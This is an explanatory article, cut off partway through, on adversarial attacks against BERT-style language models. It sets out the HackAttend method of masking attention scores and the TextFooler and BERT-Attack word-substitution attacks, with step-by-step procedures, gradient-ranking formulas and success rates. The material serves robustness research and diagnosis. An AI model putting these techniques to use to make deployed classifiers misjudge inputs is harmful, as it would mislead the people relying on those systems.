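# Adversarial attacks on the attention scores of pre-trained transformer language models

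## Self-attention and adversarial attacks on text

Transformer language models, which include BERT and today's chatbots, process text partly through self-attention. For every pair of words, the model computes a number that determines how much one word's representation draws on the other's. An adversarial attack on attention scores changes a few of these numbers without changing the text. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier correctly labeled "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as negative. When the researchers blocked the connection between "a" and "emotional" in one of the model's 144 attention matrices, the label changed to positive, although the sentence and the trained parameters were the same.

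Most research on attacking language models changes the input words. Liong and colleagues instead change the attention scores inside the model, which they present as a diagnostic rather than an attack for real-world use. They suspect that the architecture makes these models fragile to small word changes. If they are right, a model with more robust attention should also better withstand adversarial changes to its input. Evaluating this idea requires some background on how attention works and how researchers carry out and score word attacks.

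### How self-attention works

A tokenizer first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The *Glossary* in the documentation for Hugging Face's transformer library shows BERT's tokenizer splitting "VRAM" into "V", "RA" and "M". Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

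The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), also has a residual connection around each step, which adds the step's output to its input. A token's vector therefore keeps much of what it already held, whatever attention contributes.

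The attention step begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are used to match tokens, and values carry the content that moves between them. The attention score for one token attending to another is the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. For example, if the query of "a" in the phrase "a dull film" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key of "dull" is (1, 3, 1, 1), the dot product is 4. Here $d = 4$, so the score is 4/2 = 2.

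A function called the softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the row's total:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights in a row are never negative and always sum to 1. A full attention matrix for the phrase might look like this, with each score followed by its weight:

| Token attending | to "a" | to "dull" | to "film" |
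|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 1 → 0.21 | 2 → 0.58 | 1 → 0.21 |
| "dull" | 0 → 0.09 | 1 → 0.24 | 2 → 0.67 |
| "film" | 0 → 0.09 | 2 → 0.67 | 1 → 0.24 |

The attention output for "a" is then 0.21 times its own value vector, plus 0.58 times the value of "dull", plus 0.21 times the value of "film". Stacking all the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ puts the whole operation on one line:

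$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each cell of the matrix is an attention entry for one token attending to another or to itself, so a text of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ entries.

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of the queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. (A gradient measures how much one quantity moves when another changes slightly, and training depends on it.)

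A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. Using several heads lets each pick up a different relation, while a single head has to average over everything relevant to a token. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected their trained model, they saw heads performing different tasks, and many appeared to track sentence structure or meaning. Having several heads also means that an attacker who blocks the entry for a pair of words in one head leaves that pair connected in all the others.

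### Ordinary uses of attention masks

Every transformer can already block an entry with an attention mask, a matrix that the layer adds to the scores just before the softmax. A 0 in a cell leaves the score unchanged, while minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero because $e^{-\infty} = 0$.

One common use of masking is to hide padding. Models process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds blank tokens to the shorter ones. In Hugging Face's example, one sentence has 8 tokens and the other 19, so the first gets 11 blanks. The user-facing mask is a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each blank. Inside the model, each 0 becomes a column of minus infinities (in practice, very large negative numbers) in the score matrix, so that no token attends to a blank.

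The other common mask hides later tokens. A text-generating model learns by predicting the next token, and the exercise would be pointless if the answer were available through attention. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. For a text of four tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use as their illustration, the mask is

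$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both masks depend only on the positions of tokens, not their meaning, and the same mask normally applies in every head of every layer. An attacker can use the same mechanism much more selectively, by choosing a head and blocking individual cells that the model's answer depends on.

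### BERT-base

The classifier in the opening example is a version of BERT-base, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into a set of vectors for tasks such as classification and does not generate text. It has no mask over later tokens, so every token can attend to the whole input. Devlin and colleagues note that the absence of this mask is nearly the only architectural difference between BERT-base and OpenAI's first GPT model.

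BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 attention matrices for every input. Its token vectors have 768 components, split evenly among the 12 heads in a layer. Each head therefore has 64 components and divides its dot products by 8, the square root of 64. In the tests by Liong and colleagues, sentences from the film-review dataset SST-2 averaged about 25 tokens. An input of that length has 625 attention entries per matrix and 90,000 across the model.

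Training happens in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from unlabelled text. BERT's came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a placeholder, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This is called masked language modelling. It differs from attention masking, which blocks connections between words but leaves the words themselves in the input. BERT also learned to tell whether two passages followed each other in the source.

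In fine-tuning, developers train the pre-trained model further on labelled examples of one task. BERT's tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of every input, and the final vector of that token represents the whole text. For sentiment classification, the only new part is a small output layer that maps this vector to a positive and a negative score, but fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2 this way, and report that each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

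BERT-base is small and old by current standards. Jurafsky and Martin observe that encoders tend to be much smaller than text-generating models. Their example, Llama 3, has 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as BERT-base. Liong and colleagues list studying only encoders as a limitation, and a number measured on BERT-base may not hold for a large chatbot.

### Adversarial examples and word-substitution attacks

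An adversarial example is an input altered to change a model's prediction while staying close to the original. The term comes from 2013 work in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made neural networks misclassify images by slightly changing the pixels. Text is harder to attack than images, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount, and because the altered text has to preserve the meaning of the original.

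Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put this into a formula. For a model $F$ and a text $X$, an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ counts as adversarial if

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where Sim is a measure of similarity between texts and $\epsilon$ is the least similarity allowed. An attack on attention scores meets the second condition trivially, since the text is identical. Its size needs some other yardstick.

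TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, searches for such texts by swapping words. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is dull and the acting flat" as negative with a confidence of 0.95 (the sentence and its numbers are invented). The attack goes as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence falls. Without "dull" it drops to 0.70, without "flat" to 0.85, and the other words hardly matter. "Dull" therefore heads the list. The program leaves out stop words such as "the", since swapping them would wreck the grammar.
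2. Collect up to 50 near-synonyms of the top word, using word vectors built for finding synonyms and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. Discard any with a different part of speech, and any that move the sentence as a whole too far from its original meaning, as judged by a separate sentence-encoding model.
3. Try the survivors one at a time. If any of them flips the label, keep the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the confidence most, say "muted", at 0.62, and go on to the next word.
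4. Replacing "flat" with "level" brings the confidence down to 0.41. The label flips to positive and the attack ends.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but takes its substitutes from a pre-trained BERT. It ranks words by replacing each with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it leaves the chosen word in place and uses BERT to predict which words would fit at that position. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog". Because BERT takes in the whole sentence, its candidates suit their context better than entries from a fixed synonym list. However, BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues filter out the antonyms with a dictionary.

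Jin and colleagues report that human judges still classified samples of the altered texts correctly and found them similar in meaning to the originals and acceptably grammatical. Individual cases can be less convincing. Liong and colleagues show BERT-Attack flipping a model's verdict on "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" by changing "solid" to "hard". The two words can be synonyms when they describe a physical object, but hardly when they describe a film, and some readers would see less praise in the second version. Counting this case as a successful attack therefore overstates how clear the model's mistake is.

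Both attacks are old, but researchers still use them to test robustness. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5 with both. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler and two other older attacks, and acknowledges that the standard toolkit, TextAttack, offers few attacks newer than 2021. The field has also widened, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers word substitution alongside prompt injection and the planting of text in documents to mislead search systems and the language models that grade their results.

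### What the attacker must know

NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In practice, access to the parameters is the most useful, because the attacker can use them to compute gradients and find directly which parts of the input or computation the output depends on. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST also separates black-box attackers who receive confidence scores from those who receive only the final label.

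TextFooler and BERT-Attack are score-based black-box attacks. They use the model's confidence to rank words, so they would have to work differently against a service that returned only "positive" or "negative". The attack on attention scores in the opening example is white-box, since Liong and colleagues use the entries' gradients to choose which ones to block. It also requires the ability to write a mask into the running model, whereas a word attacker only has to submit a text.

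### Measuring robustness

Three measures recur in this research. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it gets right after an attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs that the attack turns into errors.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 sentences right, and an attack flips 27 of those 90. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 63%, and the attack success rate is 27/90, or 30%. The success rate excludes the ten sentences the classifier had already misclassified. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* instead defines a robustness score as 1 minus the fraction of attack attempts that succeed. In this example, the score would be 0.73 if the attacker tried all 100 sentences and 0.70 if the attacker tried only the 90 that were classified correctly.

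None of these figures means much without the size of the change that produced it, so word-attack papers also give the share of words replaced and the number of queries to the model. Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, with 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries per text (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
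|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| AG's News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake-news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

On IMDB, BERT-Attack had a success rate of about 87% and replaced fewer than one word in twenty. But on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler was more effective when the attacker altered the second sentence, reducing accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack.

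In all these tests, the attacker queried the model under test until it failed. Producing the altered texts once, against one model, and reusing them on others takes less work. But such a fixed adversarial test set is a weaker test of robustness, because another model can do well on it only because the texts weren't designed to fool that model. The difference matters most when evaluating defences such as adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbations. NIST warns that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks.

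## What masking an attention score does to a layer's output

The masks that hide padding and later tokens are special cases of a more general formula. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, write it as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}} + \mu\right)V$$

where $\mu$ has one cell per attention entry, and each cell is either 0 or minus infinity. Each head can have its own $\mu$.

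Because the softmax makes every row sum to 1, a blocked entry's weight goes to the other entries in the row, in proportion to their existing weights. Wu and colleagues show this for the phrase "a smile on your face" in the first layer of BERT. Once a mask stops "on" from attending to "smile", "on" attends strongly to "your" instead.

### The exact change in one row

Suppose entry $j$ has weight $a$ and value $v$, and the row's output is $o$. Blocking the entry removes its term from the softmax's denominator, which shrinks to $1 - a$ times its old size, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. The remaining entries contributed $o - av$ before, and now contribute $(o - av)/(1 - a)$. The output therefore changes by

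$$\Delta o = \frac{o - av}{1-a} - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1-a}$$

For example, a token attends to "brilliant", "slow" and "film" with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real values are vectors, but here they are the single numbers 2, −1 and 0, which represent how favorable each word is. The output is 0.7, which is favorable on balance. If an attacker blocks "brilliant", the weights of "slow" and "film" rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output drops to −0.6. Blocking only "film" raises the output from 0.7 to 0.875.

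Standard dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes numbers inside a network, has a different effect because it acts on the weights after the softmax and multiplies the remaining ones by a fixed factor that depends only on the dropout rate. If dropout at a rate of 10% happened to remove only "brilliant", the output would be −0.3/0.9, or about −0.33, and the row of weights would no longer sum to 1.

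Engineers have derived the same formula for a different purpose. A text-generating model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so that it need not recompute them. The cache can outgrow the model: Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, put it at about 48 GB for 128,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini, whose parameters take up about 7 GB. Software therefore deletes tokens that the model can do without, and to a later token, deletion and masking are the same thing. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, proved the formula for one deleted token. Zhang and colleagues give the version for a set $J$ of tokens with total weight $P$:

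$$\Delta o = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} w_i\,(o - v_i)}{1 - P}$$

The effects of blocking several entries do not simply add up. Blocking "film" alone raises the output, but blocking it after "brilliant" leaves only "slow" and lowers the output further, from −0.6 to −1. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the set of tokens whose removal changes the output least is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. In their tests on small sets, scoring tokens one at a time came within 16% of the best choice in the median case. However, they were choosing among tokens with little weight, and interactions are stronger among the high-weight tokens that an attacker wants to block.

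The formula requires $a$ to be less than 1, as *PeekKV* (2026) notes, because at least one score in the row must remain unmasked for the softmax. If an attacker sets every score in a row to exactly minus infinity, the result is undefined.

The change also equals $a(u - v)$, where $u$ is the weighted average of the remaining values. In the example, $u$ is −0.6, and $0.5 \times (-0.6 - 2)$ is again −1.3. This form shows that the change stays finite even when $a$ is close to 1, and that the new output always lies within the range of the remaining values. It also separates the weight the mask removes, $a$, from the difference in content, $u - v$. *MomentKV* (2026) measured both for deleted tokens in LLaMA-3-8B and found an average error of over 20% of the output's size. Most of the error came from the difference in content, because the average of the deleted values was nearly perpendicular to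 the average of the kept ones.

### Ranking entries by their gradients

An attacker can use gradients to estimate the effect of blocking each attention score. This takes one backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a model's parameters. Blocking the scores one at a time would take far longer, because even a short sentence has tens of thousands of them.

Raising $\mu_j$ slightly increases entry $j$'s own weight at the rate $a(1-a)$ and decreases every other weight $w_i$ at the rate $a w_i$. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

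$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial \mu_j} = a(1-a)v - a(o - av) = a\,(v - o)$$

The attacker wants to increase the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $o$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_j} = a\; g \cdot (v - o)$$

Blocking moves $\mu_j$ down, from 0 to minus infinity. It therefore tends to raise the loss where this gradient is negative, and the most negative entries are the best targets. In the example, suppose that the correct label is "positive" and the loss grows by 1 for every unit that the output falls, so $g = -1$:

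| Entry | Weight | Value | Gradient of output | Gradient of loss | Output after blocking | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| "slow" | 0.3 | −1 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 1.43 | +0.73 |
| "film" | 0.2 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.875 | +0.175 |

The attacker benefits only from blocking "brilliant". Blocking "slow" would help the model, although its gradient is nearly as large in absolute size. The gradients in a row always sum to zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so positive gradients are balanced by negative ones. An attacker who ranked entries by absolute gradient would therefore select many whose removal makes the correct answer more likely. Liong and colleagues also take their gradients just before the softmax.

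### Where the gradient is a poor guide

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in an attention score, but masking lowers the score to minus infinity. If the attacker lowers the score for "brilliant" by 1, the output falls to 0.10, close to the gradient's linear estimate of 0.05. If the attacker lowers it by 5, the output falls to −0.58, far from the linear estimate of −2.55. As the score falls further, the output levels off at −0.6.

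The gradient is still useful for ranking because it has a simple relation to the exact change:

$$\Delta o = -\frac{1}{1-a}\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial \mu_j}$$

When an entry's attention weight $a$ is small, the gradient of the output with respect to its score is almost the same size as the change caused by masking it. At a weight of 0.5 the gradient is half the true change, and at 0.99 it is a hundredth. Ranking entries by gradient can therefore put them in the wrong order. In a row with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values 1 and 0, masking the larger entry changes the output by −0.9, but the gradient is only 0.09. In another row, with weights of 0.5 each and values 0.6 and 0, masking the entry with value 0.6 changes the output by only −0.3, but the gradient is 0.15. An attacker who relied on the gradients would choose the second entry, which does less damage. Dividing each gradient by $1 - a$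 removes this error and takes very little computation.

Interpretability researchers met the same problem when they used gradients to find which parts of a model produce a behavior. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of replacing individual queries and keys with those from another prompt. In the language model Pythia-12B, the gradient estimate missed many important queries and keys, especially where the replacement changed the attention weights a lot. To address this, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the model.

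When one entry holds nearly all the weight in a row, every gradient in that row is close to zero. Liong and colleagues report that this made ranking by gradient impractical in some heads, where they use the attention scores instead. But the scores don't take the values into account. For example, a row with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 1, 2 and 0 has an output of 1, and the output is still 1 after the first entry is blocked. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a token matters only if it has non-negligible weight and its value differs from the current output.

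### From one head to the model's answer

After the attention step, a token's vector is the sum of its previous vector and one contribution from each head, so a mask in one head changes only one term. If the attacker masks entries in several heads of the same layer, the total change to the vector is exactly the sum of the changes to those heads' contributions.

In the next layer, the altered vector produces a different query, key and value, and the change starts to spread to other tokens. Later layers may amplify or counteract it. Kramár and colleagues found cases where a component's direct effect nearly cancelled its indirect effect through later layers. A small error in either estimate can then make an important component look irrelevant. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all heads with gradients, flagging the estimates likely to be wrong, and correcting only the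 flagged ones. The correction uses a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes.

BERT's sentiment classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token, so in the last layer, layer 12, only that token's row of attention scores can affect the answer. For a 25-token input, that row holds 25 of the 625 entries in each attention matrix, and masking any of the other 600 leaves the answer unchanged.

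The label flips if the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, falls below zero. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5 for each unit that the head's output falls. Blocking "brilliant" then reduces the margin by 0.65, to 0.35, so the label stays the same. Also blocking it in a second head with the same weights, values and influence would reduce the margin to −0.30 and flip the label. If the margin had started at 0.5, blocking the word in the first head alone would have flipped the label.

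Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, tested how well such estimates predict the effect on a model's answer. They removed sets of tokens from the cache of LLaMA3.1-8B and measured how much its next-token probabilities actually changed. They then checked whether four scores put the sets in the same order, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement:

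| Score for a set of removed tokens | Rank correlation with the true effect |
|---|---|
| Attention weight removed | 0.45 |
| Change in the attention output | 0.53 |
| Estimated effect on the prediction, token by token, then summed | 0.67 |
| Estimated effect on the prediction, for the whole set at once | 0.77 |

The estimates of the effect on the prediction follow each change along the residual connections to the model's output but leave out how later layers respond. Even so, they did much better than the change in the attention output alone, which suggests that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. The gap between 0.67 and 0.77 comes from interactions among the removed tokens. The sets of removed tokens were large, so a mask that blocks a few chosen cells may behave differently.

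### Scores, weights, keys and values

An attacker with access to the inside of a model could alter attention in other ways, and they differ in how far the change reaches within a head:

| Alteration | Where it acts | Effect on a row's output |
|---|---|---|
| Set one score to minus infinity | One entry, with the rest of its row rescaled | $a(o-v)/(1-a)$ |
| Set one weight to zero after the softmax | One entry | $-av$ |
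| Change one token's query | All scores in that token's row | New weights in one row |
| Change one token's key | All scores in that token's column | New weights in every row that attends to it |
| Change one token's value by $\Delta v$ | The content of that token's column | $a\,\Delta v$ in each row, with unchanged weights |

Zeroing an attention weight after the softmax changes the output in proportion to the token's value, while masking its score before the softmax changes the output in proportion to the distance between that value and the output. If the value is 0, zeroing the weight therefore has no effect, but masking the score can still change the output, as in the "film" example. Changing a word in the text, by contrast, normally alters that token's query, key and value in every head, and in later layers it also alters those of other tokens.

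### Mathematical limits on attention's sensitivity

Mathematicians describe how sensitive a function is with its Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \leq L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$. If a network has a small constant, small changes to the input can have only small effects. For standard attention no such constant exists, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). Their proof considers a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are then zero and its weights uniform. A slight nudge to the vector tilts the weights towards some tokens and away from others, and the further apart those tokens' vectors lie, the more the output moves. Nothing in the formula limits how far apart they can be.

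In practice, normalization keeps the vectors within some radius $R$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ tokens within that radius, the constant of one head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n\big)^{1/2}$$

Here $W_V$ is the learned matrix that produces the values, and $A$ combines the matrices for queries and keys, including the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the text's length, so attention can be twice as sensitive on a text four times as long. With a mask over later tokens, $4n+1$ becomes $n+1$. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which the sensitivity of BERT's attention does grow this fast. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, it grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of the length. In the pre-trained GPT-2, however, sensitivity could grow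 faster than the square root, apparently because the model's token vectors also got larger in longer texts.

That bound is the same however a head distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that takes the weights into account:

$$\|W_V\|\,\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\Big)$$

$X$ holds the input vectors and $P$ holds the attention weights. The matrix $M_i$ contains the derivatives of row $i$'s weights with respect to its scores, which an attacker also uses to rank entries. Its size peaks at 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is about 0.39 for the row with "brilliant", $1/n$ for a uniform row, and close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight. In tests on a vision transformer, this bound was tighter than earlier ones.

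These results limit how far the output can move when the input moves. A mask changes the output without changing the input, so none of them certifies a model against masks. Yudin and colleagues also show that the softmax weights move at most half as far as the scores do, but a mask moves a score infinitely far, so this gives no useful limit either.

If a row has weights 0.999 and 0.001 and values 1 and 0, its $M_i$ has a size of only 0.002, so small changes to the scores hardly affect the output. Yet blocking the larger entry takes the output from 0.999 to 0. Yudin and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty that favors rows that are either very concentrated or very even, and in one setting accuracy under a strong pixel attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%. The concentrated rows might be a weakness against an attacker who can write masks.

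The bounds do apply to the layers after the masked one, because masking changes only their input. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that such guarantees loosen quickly with depth. A step with a residual connection has a bound of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the function it adds, and the bounds of successive steps multiply. If each of BERT-base's 24 such steps added a function with a constant of 1, the combined bound would be $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, even without counting normalization. That is far too loose to rule out a flipped label.

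## HackAttend: how the attack builds its mask and what it achieved

Liong and colleagues' HackAttend attack searches for a mask that makes a model get a particular text wrong. Trying every possible mask would take too long, because a 15-token text has 225 entries in each attention matrix, and there are 25,200 ways to choose just two of them. HackAttend therefore ranks the layers, heads and entries by how much they seem to matter for the text, tries the most promising mask first, and stops as soon as the model's answer changes.

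### The algorithm

The attacker sets the masking rate α and the largest number of layers, and of heads per layer, that the search may visit. The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the text with nothing blocked, followed by a backward pass. This gives the gradient of the loss for every cell of the mask, in all 144 matrices at once.
2. Mask all the heads in one layer, record how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and repeat for every other layer. A layer gets the top score if masking it makes the answer wrong. The other layers rank by the fall in probability.
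3. In the highest-ranked layer, mask one head at a time and rank the heads in the same way.
4. In the highest-ranked head, sort the entries by gradient and block the top α share.
5. Run the model with this mask. If the answer is wrong, the attack has succeeded. If not, go back to step 4 with the next head.
6. When the permitted heads in a layer run out, go back to step 3 with the next layer. When the permitted layers run out, the attack has failed.

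At a masking rate of 1%, the attack blocks two of the 225 entries in a head's matrix for a 15-token text.

Liong and colleagues do not specify how they mask a whole head in steps 2 and 3, where blocking every score would leave the softmax undefined. One workable method is to replace the head's output with zeros, as Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* to find out how many heads they could remove from a trained model.

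For heads where the gradients vanish, HackAttend uses attention scores instead. Liong and colleagues credit this substitute to Michel and colleagues, who actually measure a head's importance with a gradient. They take the absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to a switch on the head's output, and average it over many texts. Taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative derivatives from different texts from cancelling out. An attack on a single text doesn't average over texts, and it needs the sign of the derivative.

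The published description is inconsistent about that sign. The algorithm listing uses the "largest" gradients, but a later experiment refers to ranking by "negative gradient". When the mask is added to the scores, the attack should block the entries with the most negative gradients. The two descriptions would agree if "largest" meant most negative, or if the program's mask used 1 for a blocked entry, which would reverse every sign. If the program ranked by absolute size, it would waste part of its budget. It probably did not block the entries with the most positive gradients, because the attack did much better than random masks.

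It is also unclear whether the entries blocked in one head stay blocked when the attack moves to the next. The instructions released with the code do not answer either question. This affects how to interpret a success, because a mask accumulated over 50 heads would be a much larger intervention than a mask in one. As explained below, the test results suggest that each trial starts with a fresh mask.

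### An example from film reviews

If BERT's tokenizer splits none of the words, the sentence from the opening example, "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience.", has eight tokens, including the full stop and two special tokens. Each attention matrix then has 64 entries, so a single entry is more than 1% of the matrix. The attack blocked one entry, from "a" to "emotional" in head 10 of layer 2, and attention from "a" shifted to "inconsistent".

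Liong and colleagues explain that "emotional" carries a local emotional cue and that the mask diverted the model to a less informative word. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because "inconsistent" is the main reason the sentence sounds negative, and extra attention to it should have made the negative label more secure. The attention weights alone can't explain the change, because the effect also depends on the value vectors and on the ten layers that follow. The mask also altered the vector of "a", which the classifier does not use directly, so the change could reach the answer only through attention in later layers.

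### The model and the four tasks

Liong and colleagues attacked only BERT-base, which they fine-tuned separately for four tasks:

- SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative.
- DREAM gives a dialogue and a question about it, with three possible answers.
- HellaSWAG gives the beginning of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, of which the model has to pick the most plausible.
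- ReClor gives a short argument and a question about its logic, with four possible answers, much like a law school admission test.

In the three multiple-choice tasks, BERT normally processes the passage once with each option, scores each option, and chooses the one with the highest score. The attack succeeds if any wrong option scores higher than the right one.

The researchers cut all inputs at 128 tokens. This did not affect SST-2, where the longest sentence had 55 tokens. ReClor inputs averaged 125 tokens after cutting, so the limit must have removed part of many of the arguments the model was asked about.

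The experiments cover only one model, from 2018, although the paper's abstract describes "state-of-the-art" language models as heavily vulnerable. Liong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study encoder-decoder models such as T5 or text generators such as GPT. They ran the attacks on a single graphics card and cite limited resources as the reason for leaving out large language models. They intended the method as a diagnostic, not for real-world attacks, so they can assume that the attacker knows the correct answer.

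### Success rates

In the full version of the attack, the search could visit all 12 layers and all 12 heads in each. In a restricted version, it could visit 6 layers and 6 heads in each, or 36 matrices in total. With a masking rate of 1%, the results were:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (full) | Success rate (full) | Success rate (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% | 91.2% |
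| HellaSWAG | 39.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| ReClor | 51.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 67.8% | 27.4% | 10.2% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 98% for perturbations of 1%. That rate holds for the three multiple-choice tasks, but on SST-2 the attack failed on nearly three quarters of the sentences the model had classified correctly. The simple average over the four tasks is about 82%.

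Liong and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in how much they rely on attention. A sentiment classifier can often work from a few keywords, while a model answering questions about a dialogue has to connect distant parts of the text. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their main evidence for it is the difference in success rates it is meant to explain.

Wu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They trained a mask-generating component alongside the model, with a penalty for every entry it masked. In sentiment analysis, masking specific keywords was enough to cause an error, while reading comprehension required more masking because the important words were scattered across the text. Both results could be right. Wu and colleagues' component could mask a keyword in every layer at once. If HackAttend masks only one head at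 a time, the keyword remains available through the other heads and the residual connections.

The low figure on SST-2 has other possible explanations, including the model's confidence. BERT-base got 39.6% of HellaSWAG questions right, when guessing would have given 25%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, about half of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. Those answers would have small margins over the other options, so a small change could overturn them. On SST-2 the model was right 93.9% of the time, probably with much larger margins. Multiple-choice questions also have two or three wrong options that can overtake the right one, while SST-2 has only one wrong label. Finally, SST-2 sentences are short, so a masking rate of 1% allows only a handful of blocked entries.

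The four tasks differ in all these respects at once, so the results can't show which difference matters. A fairer test of the keyword hypothesis would compare texts of similar length on which the model had similar margins, but Liong and colleagues do not report one.

### How much each ranking step contributes

To see which parts of the algorithm matter, Liong and colleagues ran a version that visited layers and heads in random order but still chose the entries by gradient. They averaged the results over three runs. A query here is one run of the model that counts towards the attack's reported cost:

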